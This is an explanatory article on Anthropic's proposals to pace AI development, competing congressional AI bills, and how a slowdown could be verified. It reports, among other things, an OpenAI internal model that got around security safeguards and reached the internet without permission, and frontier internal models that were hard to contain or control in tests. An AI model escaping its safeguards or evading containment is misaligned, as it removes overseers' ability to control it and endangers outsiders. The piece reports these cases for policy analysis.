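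As evidence for the strategy, Amodei says that when a responsible practice attracts new recruits to Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies usually then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but worries that candidates may name a practice mainly to seem a good fit, which would mislead the other companies about its importance. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

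The last dispute concerns Anthropic's record. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he had given examples in October, including holding Mythos back for four months and turning away companies under Chinese control. Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic sometimes makes a sacrifice to do the right thing, sometimes does not, and sometimes has no real choice. Examples that a company picks itself can show that it has made sacrifices for safety, but they are little evidence of how often it refused to.

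### The leaked bill and the proposals in Congress

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. He also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the law. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. He would let Congress override state rules on subjects such as deepfakes and content labels, but would keep any override on frontier safety as narrow as possible.

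Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had been circulating a weaker proposal in Congress, a confidential bill that Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would not have needed a licence, and that the government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

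The November essay is stricter than the bill on all three points. Amodei may have changed his mind or responded to the criticism, or the essay may describe what he wants, while the bill described what he thought could pass. Anthropic's rewritten bill should make it easier to tell which explanation is right.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the AI publication Transformer, compares the three main proposals before Congress as of 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they could slow development.

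| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Could it slow development? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's five principles | A waiting period, and thresholds that can stop training | Yes, by an amount that depends on the agency |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | A model could be blocked only through a court | Hardly, except in an emergency |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Only when the regulator blocks a model |
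| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | It could slow releases, but a company could keep improving models internally |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The government could limit how fast capabilities grow | Yes, but most of it would start after 18 months |

The SAFE AI Act draft comes closest to Amodei's plan. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to outsiders, as happened to Hugging Face. But even if Congress passed it in January 2027, most of it would not take effect until July 2028. In September Amodei had worried that a group of agents could do catastrophic damage by about September 2027.

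Amodei's proposals also had few allies at first. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described their reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. Johnson reports that their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, promised to make AI regulation a top priority. Trump could still veto a bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him.

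### The record since September

Public evidence from October and November shows no sign of an industry-wide slowdown. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects as its earlier Opus 5.5. In *The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks it gave them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Constantin reports that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models on 29 November, the day before Amodei's essay.

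OpenAI's figure measures what its agents can do, though staff may also have learned to choose more suitable tasks for them. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run models for customers. Still, agents that finish twice as many research tasks make it easier to build their successors faster.

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that METR, in its November assessment, attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration at Anthropic to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. Constantin adds that Anthropic had recently said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Anthropic's February policy promised to delay only in narrow circumstances, which probably did not apply because American companies were only a few months apart.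 The November delay therefore seems to have gone beyond what the policy required.

Lotz reports that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Like Anthropic's six weeks, the delay is evidence that a company can hold back a training run, but not that its overall research slowed. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits that would change over time on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

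### What would count as slowing down

By the standard of Amodei's September essay, a company slows down if its models' capabilities grow more slowly than they otherwise would. Release dates cannot show whether this has happened, because developers train a model months before they sell it. Anthropic probably did much of the work on Fable 5.2 before Amodei asked for a slowdown, so its release does not prove that he ignored his own advice.

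A gap between releases is equally weak evidence that a company has slowed development. Suppose a company normally releases a model two months after finishing it, then extends this to five months for safety checks. Customers wait an extra three months for the next model, while the company's internal models improve as fast as before. Once releases resume, the public models also improve at the old pace, but three months further behind the internal ones.

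This gap already appears to be wide. Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported on 24 November that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

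Axios relied heavily on insiders and wrote "many" without giving a number, but neither company's response contradicted the central concern. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back. The Hugging Face attack showed that Anthropic is right about internal use. A company could also look slow to its customers because it sold nothing new, yet continue recursive self-improvement by using its best model to build the next one.

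Better evidence would come from the companies' internal data, such as the capabilities of the best internal model each month, the computing power used for capabilities research, the dates when training runs begin, and the time before a new model starts helping with research. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic could check most of these, though the company might ask them to keep some details confidential.

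Even complete figures might not settle whether Anthropic has slowed down, because they would not show how fast it would have gone without its restrictions. Suppose AI now makes a company's research twice as fast as it was in 2025, and that by the middle of 2027 it would be three times as fast without restrictions but is 2.5 times as fast with them. The company's claim that it has slowed down and its critics' claim that it is still speeding up would both be true. Scientific American quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa in June as saying that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". In this example, he would be wrong about full speed but right that the company was not slower than before.

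Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that the debate is confused because nobody knows what pacing means or how to carry it out. He warns that if supporters do not work out the mechanisms now, policymakers will adopt a flawed version later. Promises in units that outsiders can check avoid some of the confusion. Anthropic's January date and 14-day wait are promises of this kind, and a limit on research computing power would be too. An evaluator can confirm that a company kept such a promise without guessing how fast it would otherwise have gone.
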